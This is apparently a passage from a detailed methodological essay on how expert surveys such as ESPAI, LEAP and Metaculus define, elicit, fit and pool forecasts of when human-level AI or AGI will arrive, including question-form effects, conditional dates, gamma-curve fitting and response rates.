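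Respondents may also misread the questions. In the 2023 data, 196 people gave answers that implied a falling probability over time, and seven of them had given fixed-years answers that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing it among the three dates. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but the same misreading can produce figures that look normal. A respondent who writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years may mean that HLMI is certain within 40 years, while analysts will read the answer as a 50% chance by then. This error makes fixed-years forecasts later than respondents intended, but it would have to be far more common than the seven known cases to double the forecast wait for HLMI.

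One fixed-probabilities prompt can also be misread. The 2022 questionnaire asks how many years will pass "before you think there is a small/even/high chance" that the occupation the respondent expects to be among the last to become automatable will do so. Taken literally, this asks when the respondent will change her mind. If she already thinks the job has an even chance of becoming automatable one day, her literal answer for an even chance is zero years. Probably few people read it that way, but anyone who did would have given too early a date.

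### Which form to believe

If both forms of the question measured what respondents believe, the two groups' answers would differ only by chance. They differ by a factor of about two, so at least one form must be distorting the answers. The size of the difference doesn't show which one, and both could be. Some respondents may also have had no belief about HLMI's date before taking the survey.

A question format can record people's beliefs accurately and still produce bad forecasts if those beliefs are wrong, so the two kinds of accuracy need separate tests. Researchers could find out which format better reflects beliefs by giving both to the same people, showing them where their answers conflict, and recording which set they keep. To find out which format predicts better, they would need to compare forecasts with events. The arrival of HLMI would not be enough to show this, because a single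 date such as 2045 would be unsurprising under either forecast.

Milestones are more promising because there are many of them, but the two that Zhang and colleagues counted as achieved by the start of 2022 barely help. For outperforming professional testers at all Atari games, the 2016 median was a 50% chance within 10 years, whether respondents named years or gave probabilities. For beating top poker players, respondents who named years gave a median of three years, which was almost exactly right. Those who gave probabilities put a 70% chance on it happening within 10 years. That was also reasonable, but 10 years was the shortest period they were offered, so nobody can tell whether they expected the win in three years or eight.

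The fixed-probabilities form gives the 50% date directly, whereas with the fixed-years form analysts often have to extrapolate it from probabilities well below one half. The fixed-years form is better for finding the chance of HLMI within the next decade or two, and doubters can answer it without naming a year. These practical advantages do not show which form is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they do not know, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also regard the question as open.

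AI Impacts deals with this by giving the two forms equal weight. Counting from the autumn of 2023, people who named years gave HLMI an even chance by about 2040, and people who gave probabilities gave it an even chance by about 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them. Equal weighting is a convention for cases where nobody has grounds to prefer either form. If the true odds lie between the two forecasts, the average will be better than either alone. But if both groups expect HLMI too early, the 2057 forecast is better than the average, and if both expect it too late, the 2040 forecast is better.

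Using the same weights in every wave at least makes the waves easier to compare with one another, but comparisons with other surveys need more care. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for all their scenario dates in the fixed-probabilities form. That form gives earlier dates in ESPAI, so their dates are best compared with the answers of ESPAI respondents who also named years. For HLMI in 2023, that means using 17 years rather than the pooled 24.

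## How other surveys define the event and decide whether it has happened

Survey researchers set different thresholds for how much work machines must be able to do, how well and at what cost. Most also don't specify who would decide whether machines had met the threshold. News reports still often treat forecasts of "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as estimates of the same date. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that AGI began as a technical term and that its meaning has since shifted.

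### From most professions to 99% of tasks

Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asked only about machines that could do most professions to the standard of a typical human. This definition is loose because "most" could mean anything above half, and "a typical human" could mean a typical person or a typical member of the profession. The first reading of "a typical human" sets a much easier test, since a typical person can't fly a plane or fill a tooth. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the 170 respondents' median estimate was an even chance of the event by 2040.

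In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave two groups of researchers nearly the same definition that Müller and Bostrom had used. People who had published at AI conferences gave a date of 2065 and robotics specialists gave 2061, both much later than Müller and Bostrom's result, so surveys with similar wording can still produce very different dates. Walsh had expected researchers who don't work on general intelligence to be more cautious, and groups with a special interest in AGI had supplied more than 40% of Müller and Bostrom's answers.

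Gruetzemacher and colleagues replaced words such as "most" with percentages. In 2018 they asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching these levels within 10, 25 and 50 years. The median for 99% is 25 years later than the median for 90%, so two groups of researchers could get dates decades apart just because one asked about "almost all" tasks and the other about "every" task.

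The questionnaire may have stretched these intervals by listing the percentages in ascending order. Someone who had just written 25 years for 90% of tasks would naturally write a much higher number for 99%. ESPAI respondents were not shown a series of percentages. Their 2016 forecast of 45 years for "every task" was still shorter than the 50 years for 99% of tasks, which is another sign that they may not have been thinking of the hardest tasks.

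Two of the 2018 scenarios required a single system to do all the work, while the others allowed a collection of specialised systems. Requiring a single system raised the median forecast for 90% of tasks from 25 years to 32.5 years but did not change the median for 99%.

The percentages would be very hard to check. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018. To confirm that, someone would have to list everything people are paid to do, decide what counts as one task, and test machines on each. The team also left answers of "never" out of its date calculations. All fifteen respondents who gave that answer to any scenario gave it for 99% of tasks. If those answers counted as later than any date, the median of all 164 respondents would be at about the 55th percentile of the remaining answers.

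Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey used a threshold close to Gruetzemacher's 90%: machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Its 50% date was 2060, 17 years later than the 2043 date for Gruetzemacher's 90% threshold a year earlier. Part of the difference may come from the higher standard, since a paid translator is much better at translating than a typical human. But some of Zhang's respondents gave probabilities for set years, which tends to produce later dates, while all of Gruetzemacher's respondents gave years. About a quarter of Gruetzemacher's respondents also came from a conference on human-level AI, and that group gave earlier dates. The published results can't show how much of the 17-year gap is due to the definition.

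Zhang's team questioned 49 ESPAI respondents again, using the harder HLMI definition. These respondents gave a 50% date of 2076, 16 years after the main sample's date for the easier event. One would expect a later date for the harder event. But when the team re-analysed the full 2016 sample by the same method, the 50% date for the harder event was 2058, two years before the date the 2019 survey gave for the easier one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the definition, because different people answered and nobody assigned the definitions at random.

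| Forecast | Threshold | Condition | Who judges | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | Science continues undisrupted | Nobody named | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, at or above the level of a typical human | "Never" answers left out | Nobody named | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, same standard | "Never" answers left out | Nobody named | 2068 |
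| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | None stated | Nobody named | 2060 |
| ESPAI (HLMI), 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues undisrupted | Nobody named | 2042 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of named tests | None | Metaculus, by rules set in advance | Changes as forecasters update |
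| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set of tests | None | Metaculus, by rules set in advance | Changes as forecasters update |
| LEAP, 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | The panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | A majority of the panel | 2050 with the condition, about 2057 without |

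### Settling the question in advance

If a company announced that it had built HLMI, there would be no agreed judge of whether the ESPAI respondents had been right. Similar claims have already been made about AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

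Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, tries to avoid such arguments by specifying in advance what will count. It has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", so a headline about "the Metaculus date for AGI" could refer to either. Both require a single system to pass a set of named tests. This makes the forecasts much easier to score than a survey answer about "every task", but the tests cover only a small sample of what people do for a living, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace most workers.

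Even when a forecasting question names a test, it has to specify how the test is run. The AGI Society cites Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which AI systems have to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A question with a threshold of 90% would therefore need to state which setup counted.

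### LEAP and its AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Every month, the institute questions 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public and superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

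For many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess, by naming the values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Not every panellist answers every survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises replies from 277 experts.

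LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can show who changed their mind. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by more than one. A new sample each time would have shown only the small rise in the average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that a panel may help to separate real changes of view from noise. Two answers per person are not enough to do this, because a panellist who moved by a level may have learned something or may just have answered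 less carefully.

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

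LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in some respects and harder in others. A system could qualify even if it couldn't fit a pipe, or if it cost three times as much as an employee. But it has to be on sale, so a laboratory prototype wouldn't qualify, however good it was. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating nine professionals out of ten, so readers of the footnote and readers of the main text may form different ideas of what the experts forecast.

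The LEAP panel also decides whether the event has happened. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. Panellists might take years to recognise AGI, or might announce it too soon, so the forecast depends on their judgement as well as on the technology. Because the question runs to 2100, the panellists who decide will probably not be the ones who made the forecast.

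### What the condition does to the date

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100, so reporting them as "experts give AGI an even chance by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

Let G(t) be the probability of agreement by year t, on the assumption that it comes before 2100. The probability without that assumption, F(t), is

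F(t) = 0.8 × G(t).

G is 50% by 2050, so F is only 40%. F reaches 50% when G reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The unconditional 50% date is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional curve, which falls between the 50th percentile in 2050 and the 75th in 2065. A straight line between those two points gives a date of about 2057.

| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
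|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The correction grows quickly as doubt increases. If an expert thinks agreement before 2100 is only 60% likely, her unconditional 50% date is the 83rd percentile of her conditional forecast. If she thinks it is less than 50% likely, she has no unconditional 50% date before 2100, even if her conditional answer is 2040. Superforecasters also gave agreement before 2100 a median probability of 80%, with a conditional median date of 2047, so their chance of agreement by 2047 is about 40% too.

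The estimate of 2057 combines the two medians as if one person had given both. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement at 95%, 80% and 40%, and their conditional years are 2070, 2040 and 2050 respectively. The medians are still 80% and 2050. But the first expert's unconditional date is just after 2070, the second's is some years after 2040 and the third has none before 2100, so the middle date falls in the early 2070s. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating an unconditional date for each panellist before taking the median.

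ESPAI's HLMI date is also conditional on science continuing without disruption, but AI Impacts doesn't ask how likely a disruption is, so nobody can make the same adjustment. ESPAI's 2042 and LEAP's 2050 are therefore dates for different events under different conditions.

### The 23% chance that wasn't a chance

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily a forecast of a panel's opinion can be mistaken for a forecast about the world. In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

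A share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the LEAP paper confused: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The institute asked for the share, but described the answers in a footnote as if they were about the panel's most common choice, and presented them in the main text as the chance of rapid progress.

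Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a share b to choose it if progress is not. The share she should expect is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With numbers like those in titotal's example, where p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, the expected share is 36%. Going the other way, an answer of 23% fits many different beliefs about progress:

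- If she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, p is 23%.
- If she expects 90% to choose "rapid" when it is true and 20% when it isn't, p is about 4%.
- If she expects 70% to choose it when it is true and nobody otherwise, p is about 33%.

Even this assumes that she reports an average, which is the best strategy under the institute's scoring rule because it penalises the square of the error. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, the expert with a p of 23% in titotal's example would do better to answer 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, has said that he misread the question. The answers behind the 23% are probably a mix of shares and probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

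The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the choice of question because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score every forecast. He also argued that the point had no large effect on the report's results, because several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings. titotal agrees that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, but would have asked directly for the probability of each scenario and added scoreable questions about the panel. That seems the better design, because it would have given readers the probabilities they wanted and still let the institute measure accuracy.

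Under the corrected wording, panellists had to choose the closest of three descriptions, and the slow one already included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the reporting error, objects that this is too much progress for the slowest case, noting that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. So the average expert's 28% for the slow scenario must include votes from panellists who would have chosen something slower.

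LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the scenarios again, but it covered risks and produced no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Combining these into one overall risk requires a probability for each scenario, and the 23% can't be used for that.

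### When a fifth of researchers say it is already here

A looser definition can lead some researchers to say that AGI already exists, rather than to expect it around the middle of the century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews conducted online from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

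"A wide range" sets no minimum. One respondent may have thought that writing, coding and passing exams was enough, while another may have wanted a system that could run a company. The definition also sets no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation. LEAP's definition includes both conditions, and its experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance that a majority of the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of people and the other is a probability, and the samples differ. Still, fewer researchers would probably have said that AGI exists if Cybernews had asked whether a system could beat nine out of ten professionals in every desk job.

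The poll is weak evidence about what AI researchers in general believe. The 22.3% who think AGI already exists are 23 people. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, and an online poll of this size is unlikely to be random. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, because only 20 people (19.4%) said that current methods are enough to reach AGI. At least three of the 23 who think it already exists therefore did not say so.

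## Turning many answers into one date

LEAP can report the median answer to a question because all its panellists answer in the same form. In ESPAI, half the respondents give years and the other half give probabilities, and an answer of 2045 can't sensibly be ranked against one of 30%. AI Impacts therefore turns each person's answers into a curve and then combines the curves. Respondents supply only the numbers and never see the curves, so a published date such as 2047 partly reflects the analysts' later choices.

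### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues first clean the data. If someone typed "2033" when the question asked for a number of years, they changed it to 10. They removed answers with missing numbers or falling probabilities. In 2023 this removed at most 1,356 of 17,793 sets of answers to the timing questions, or about 8%. They replaced "never" with 100 million years in 2023, and with the largest number of years that any other respondent gave in 2022. The choice of number made no difference to the 2023 results, presumably because any enormous number produces a curve that stays near zero for centuries.

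The team then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability. On such a curve, the probability that the event happens within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ.

Γ(k) is the value of the same integral when it runs to infinity, and dividing by it makes the curve climb towards 100%. The analysts can adjust only k and θ. The scale, θ, is a number of years, and doubling it doubles the time the curve takes to reach any given probability. The shape, k, controls how the probability builds up. If k is 1, the event has the same chance of happening each year, provided it hasn't happened yet. With a larger k, the curve stays low for a while and then climbs steeply.

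A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, k and θ, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. Changing θ stretches all the dates by the same factor, so the ratios between them depend only on k. Suppose a respondent gives the event a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 150. For the 50% date to be twice as far away as the 10% date, k has to be about 4.5, and a curve with that k takes 1.76 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 50%. The curve that fits her first two answers therefore reaches 90% after 35 years, instead of the 150 she gave.

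The analysts have to accept some error, so they choose the curve with the smallest average squared difference between its probabilities and hers. By year 150, the curve through her first two answers is at almost 100%, ten percentage points above her answer. Squared, that difference is only 0.01, so the curve counts as a good fit. But she gave a one-in-ten chance that the event would take more than 150 years or never happen, and the curve reduces that chance to almost zero.

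Adamczewski found similar cases when he reanalysed the 2023 data. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve, which multiplied the odds by 777. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers and missed the third, which was always the one for 10% or 90%. He considered more than 15% of the fits extremely poor but thought the typical fit was acceptable.

He recommends a different measure of error, the log loss. If a respondent's probability is p and the curve's is q, the log loss at that point is

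−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This grows without limit as q approaches 100% while p stays at 90%, so a curve that rules out something the respondent considered possible can't get a good score. Refitting the gamma curves this way removed the worst errors but hardly changed the pooled forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. One likely reason is that even the bad fits stay close to the 50% answer.

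### Why the average comes out early

The last step is to average the curves. A small example shows how the 50% date of the average can differ from what most people in the group think. Three people have exponential curves, which are gamma curves with k equal to 1:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

Here m is the number of years from now until the person's own 50% date. It is 10 for the early person, 100 for the middle person and 200 for the late person.

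| Years from now | Early person | Middle person | Late person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 3% | 20% |
| 59 | 98% | 34% | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 29% | 60% |
| 200 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 500 | 100% | 97% | 82% | 93% |

The average of the three people's probabilities reaches 50% after about 59 years, although the middle person gives 50% at year 100 and the mean of the three 50% dates is year 103. To average 50%, the three probabilities must add up to 150 percentage points. By year 59 the early person's probability is 98%, so the other two need to add up to only 52 points. If she gave the same probabilities as the middle person, the average would not reach 50% until year 124.

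Her influence on the pooled date is limited, because no one can be more than 100% sure. If she brought her 50% date forward from 10 years to one, the pooled date would only move from 59 years to 56. The late person's influence is limited too. If he changed his answer from 200 years to "never", the pooled date would move to about 100 years, which is the latest his answer could make it.

Averaging the years themselves has no such limit. One "never" would make the mean of the three dates infinite, or about 33 million years under ESPAI's rule. In the 2023 data, the mean number of years to a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Three "never" answers among nearly 400 would be enough for a mean that large. This is a good reason for ESPAI to average probabilities.

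The three summaries measure different things. If each of the three people has an equal chance of being right, the event becomes as likely as not after 59 years. That figure suits a planner who has no idea whom to believe. The middle person's answer is 100 years, which suits a journalist describing typical opinion. The average of the dates people named is 103 years, which has no obvious use.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

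Adamczewski made four changes to the 2023 analysis. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a person's answers. He took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers into one headline forecast, and he shaded the range that contains the middle half of respondents' curves. Ben Weinstein-Raun announced this work on the AI Impacts blog on 16 December 2024 in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a short post with no calculations of its own.

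| 2023 data | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for FAOL in his comparison is 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. He quotes 2116 elsewhere in the report and doesn't explain the difference.

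Adamczewski gives dates only for the combined effect of his changes and describes their separate effects in words. He says the flexible curves had a minimal effect on the numbers and the median had a large one. When he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate but applies his other changes, their 50% dates stay very close to the original ones. As a rough estimate, then, the 2073 date comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions.

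Pooling with the old method would have given somewhat different dates. If HLMI and FAOL have equal weight, the pooled mean curve is halfway between their mean curves. Drawing straight lines between the published points puts its 20% date at about 2037 and its 50% date at about 2080. Its 80% date must be after 2110, because neither mean curve reaches 80% before then. Switching to the median, with a small contribution from the flexible curves, therefore moved the 20% date about a decade later, the 50% date a few years earlier and the 80% date at least seven years earlier.

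Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and the four named occupations. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it always looks more confident. In the three-person example, the middle person gives 7% at year 10, while the early person's higher probability raises the average to 20%. By year 500 the middle person gives 97%, and the average is 93% because the late person's probability is still lower.

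For FAOL the difference is especially large because the respondents are polarised. For 2080 and 2100, most of their curves cluster near 0% or near 100%, so an average of 50% is close to almost nobody's estimate. The median isn't much better, because it can jump from a low probability to a high one as soon as the cluster near 100% becomes the majority. HLMI answers are skewed too, but Adamczewski saw no year in which they split so sharply.

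He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether analysts take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He thought this was probably a theorem but had no proof. The proof is short for an odd number of people whose curves are continuous and rising. The median probability in a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the people give at least 50% by that year. That is also exactly when the median 50% date is no later than that year. The same argument works for any other percentage. With an even number of people, the usual median averages the two middle values, so the two methods can differ, but in a sample of hundreds the difference should be tiny.

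The mean seems the better choice for anyone preparing for HLMI to arrive early. If a fifth of researchers think HLMI is likely within ten years, the mean rises accordingly, while the median would be much the same if they thought it only slightly more likely than their colleagues do. The median is better when some extreme answers are careless, because it depends less on how extreme they are.

Some forecasting researchers recommend another method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability into odds, multiplies them together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of people, and converts the result back into a probability. This method is more sensitive to very low forecasts than the ordinary mean. If two people forecast 1% and 10%, and the first then lowers their forecast to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about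 3.2% to 1.0%.

With ESPAI's data, though, one person who says 0% would make the whole result zero, and many of the curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year. Adamczewski had to replace the extreme values before he could apply the method. When he treated everything below about 10% as 10% and everything above about 90% as 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean. He considers that too drastic, because the fixed-probabilities questions ask about 10% and 90%.

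Pooling HLMI and FAOL is as much a decision about communication as about statistics. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember one number regardless of how many the survey team reports, and that giving two lets them choose the one they like. Of 20 publications he checked that cite the 2023 results, seven reported either date; six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He also points out that the original analysis already pools two question forms whose HLMI results differ by a factor of two, so an objection to pooling different questions would apply there too.

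The comparison isn't perfect, because the two forms use the same definition of the event, but a respondent could reasonably read "every task" and "all occupations" as different things. The pooled date also depends on an arbitrary weight. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the two groups count equally. If every respondent had counted equally, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight, and the pooled 50% date would have been roughly a decade earlier. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. The separate dates seem more useful when there is room to report both.

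His code may be as valuable as his dates, because it lets other researchers repeat the work and change the settings. The earlier analysis required someone to run a set of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. The flexible curves come from his commercial software, whose mathematics is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. AI Impacts planned to use the code for later waves. Portfolio doesn't say how the team pooled the 2024 answers, so a change of method may explain part of the latest shift in the dates, though probably a small part if the team only switched from the mean to the median.

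### Dates beyond the last question

In 2023, the fixed-years question about full automation of labour (FAOL) only covered years up to 2073. The pooled 50% date is 2116, so for the people who answered that question, the last 43 years are extrapolated.

Their median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Suppose one person gave exactly these answers. A gamma curve that passes through the 2% and 10% points reaches 50% after about 160 years, a Weibull curve after about 140, and a lognormal curve after about 230. All three give a probability of about half a percent at 10 years, which she could easily have rounded to 0%. Her answers are consistent with all three curves, so her 50% date depends on which type is used.

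Some respondents' answers constrain the date even less. At least 15% of this group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and therefore within 10 and 20 years too. A gamma curve that stays near zero until 2073 fits those answers almost perfectly whether it reaches 50% after 70 years or 7,000.

Yet Adamczewski found that changing the type of curve had little effect on the pooled forecasts. The three curves for the imaginary respondent suggest why. Their 50% dates are up to 90 years apart, but they give similar probabilities (26%, 28% and 22%) at year 93, when the published FAOL forecast reaches 50%. The pooled forecast for that year depends only on those probabilities, not on when each curve reaches 50%. In addition, the other half of the respondents named their own years, which limits how far their curves can move.

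A bigger problem is that all these curves keep climbing after the last answer and eventually reach 100%. The imaginary respondent's last answer was 10%, but by year 93 the curves have added another 12 to 18 percentage points. She may believe that some jobs will never be fully automatable and that the probability will level off at 15%. Fitting another curve that also climbs to 100% can't test for this possibility.

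The raw answers show roughly how much depends on that assumption. The mean probability of FAOL within 50 years in this group was 25%. If it never rose further, the pooled forecast would reach 50% only when the mean among people who named years reached 75%, which would be after 2116. AI Impacts could settle the matter by adding just two questions, one about a 100-year horizon and one about whether the event will ever happen.

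This problem is much smaller for HLMI, because the fixed-years question covers up to 40 years and the pooled 50% date was 24 years away. The mean answers to that question were 35% for 20 years and 55% for 40 years. A straight line between them reaches 50% after about 35 years. Grace and colleagues used fitted curves and got almost the same result, 34 years, for the respondents who got this question.

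### What holds under every method

Even before curve fitting, the answers show both the gap between HLMI and FAOL and the effect of question form. Among people who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

The move towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 doesn't depend on the gamma curves either. Grace and colleagues tested it on the unfitted answers of people who named years, comparing means after leaving out the highest and lowest answers. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and the wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years (13 to 62). A little over a year of each drop is the time that passed between the surveys. The evidence that both waits became shorter is strong, but the size of the change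 for FAOL is very uncertain.

The 50% date for HLMI also stays close to 2047 when Adamczewski changes the curves and takes the median. The later parts of the forecasts are much less stable. The original method puts the 80% date for FAOL at 2843, which is centuries beyond any year in the fixed-years question and is not a sound basis for planning.

### Disagreement and personal uncertainty

A pooled curve can be spread out because each person is unsure, because people disagree, or both. In the three-person example, each person's 75% date is about five times as far away as their 25% date. On the average curve, the 25% date is 14 years away and the 75% date is 200 years away, almost 15 times as far. The extra spread comes from disagreement among the three people.

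The raw 2023 answers make it possible to compare the two in the real survey. The figures below cover only people who named years, so differences between the question forms don't affect them.

| | Personal uncertainty: median years to a 10% and a 90% chance | Disagreement: years to a 50% chance, 15th to 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 to 50 | 7 to 50 |
| FAOL | 40 to 100 | 20 to 200 |

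For HLMI, each respondent's uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement between respondents. For FAOL, the typical person's 90% date is only two and a half times as far away as their 10% date, while the time until the date people give for an even chance varies by a factor of ten. The comparison is rough, because the medians come from separate questions and the middle 70% of people differs from the middle 80% of a person's probability, but the difference for FAOL is too large for that to explain. Many of these respondents seem fairly confident about a date that their colleagues would reject.

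The typical respondent who named years gave full automation a 90% chance within 100 years, so the FAOL forecast's 80% date of 2843 does not reflect the typical researcher's view. That date comes largely from a minority who gave extremely late dates, and from the way the analysts extended their curves.

The shading on Adamczewski's chart shows how much respondents disagree. In his pooled forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation anywhere from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Some of that range comes from combining answers about HLMI and FAOL, and answers to two forms of the question, so it overstates how much people would disagree if they all answered the same question. But he shaded only the middle half, because a band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the entire chart.

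## Who is asked and who answers

ESPAI's pooled curve averages the views of the people who replied. AI Impacts invites only researchers who have recently published at certain venues, and most of them do not reply. The forecast dates could change if the survey invited a different group or if more of those invited replied.

Selecting people who have published at a leading venue is a clear rule, and it means the survey team doesn't have to choose experts by reputation. But the rule includes a doctoral student with one co-authored paper and excludes an engineer who trains large models at a company and doesn't publish. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

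| Wave | Who received an invitation | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

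The 2022 survey received 738 replies, a 17% response rate, which implies about 4,300 invitations. Grace and colleagues wrote to only half of the eligible authors that year because they shared the address list with another survey. For 2023, they found addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors, and 1,607 of their messages bounced.

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The team analysed only 1,580 of the 2,052 replies because the rest, almost a quarter, came from people invited by mistake. The 10% response rate covers everyone who was invited, and the rate among the intended authors may have been higher or lower.

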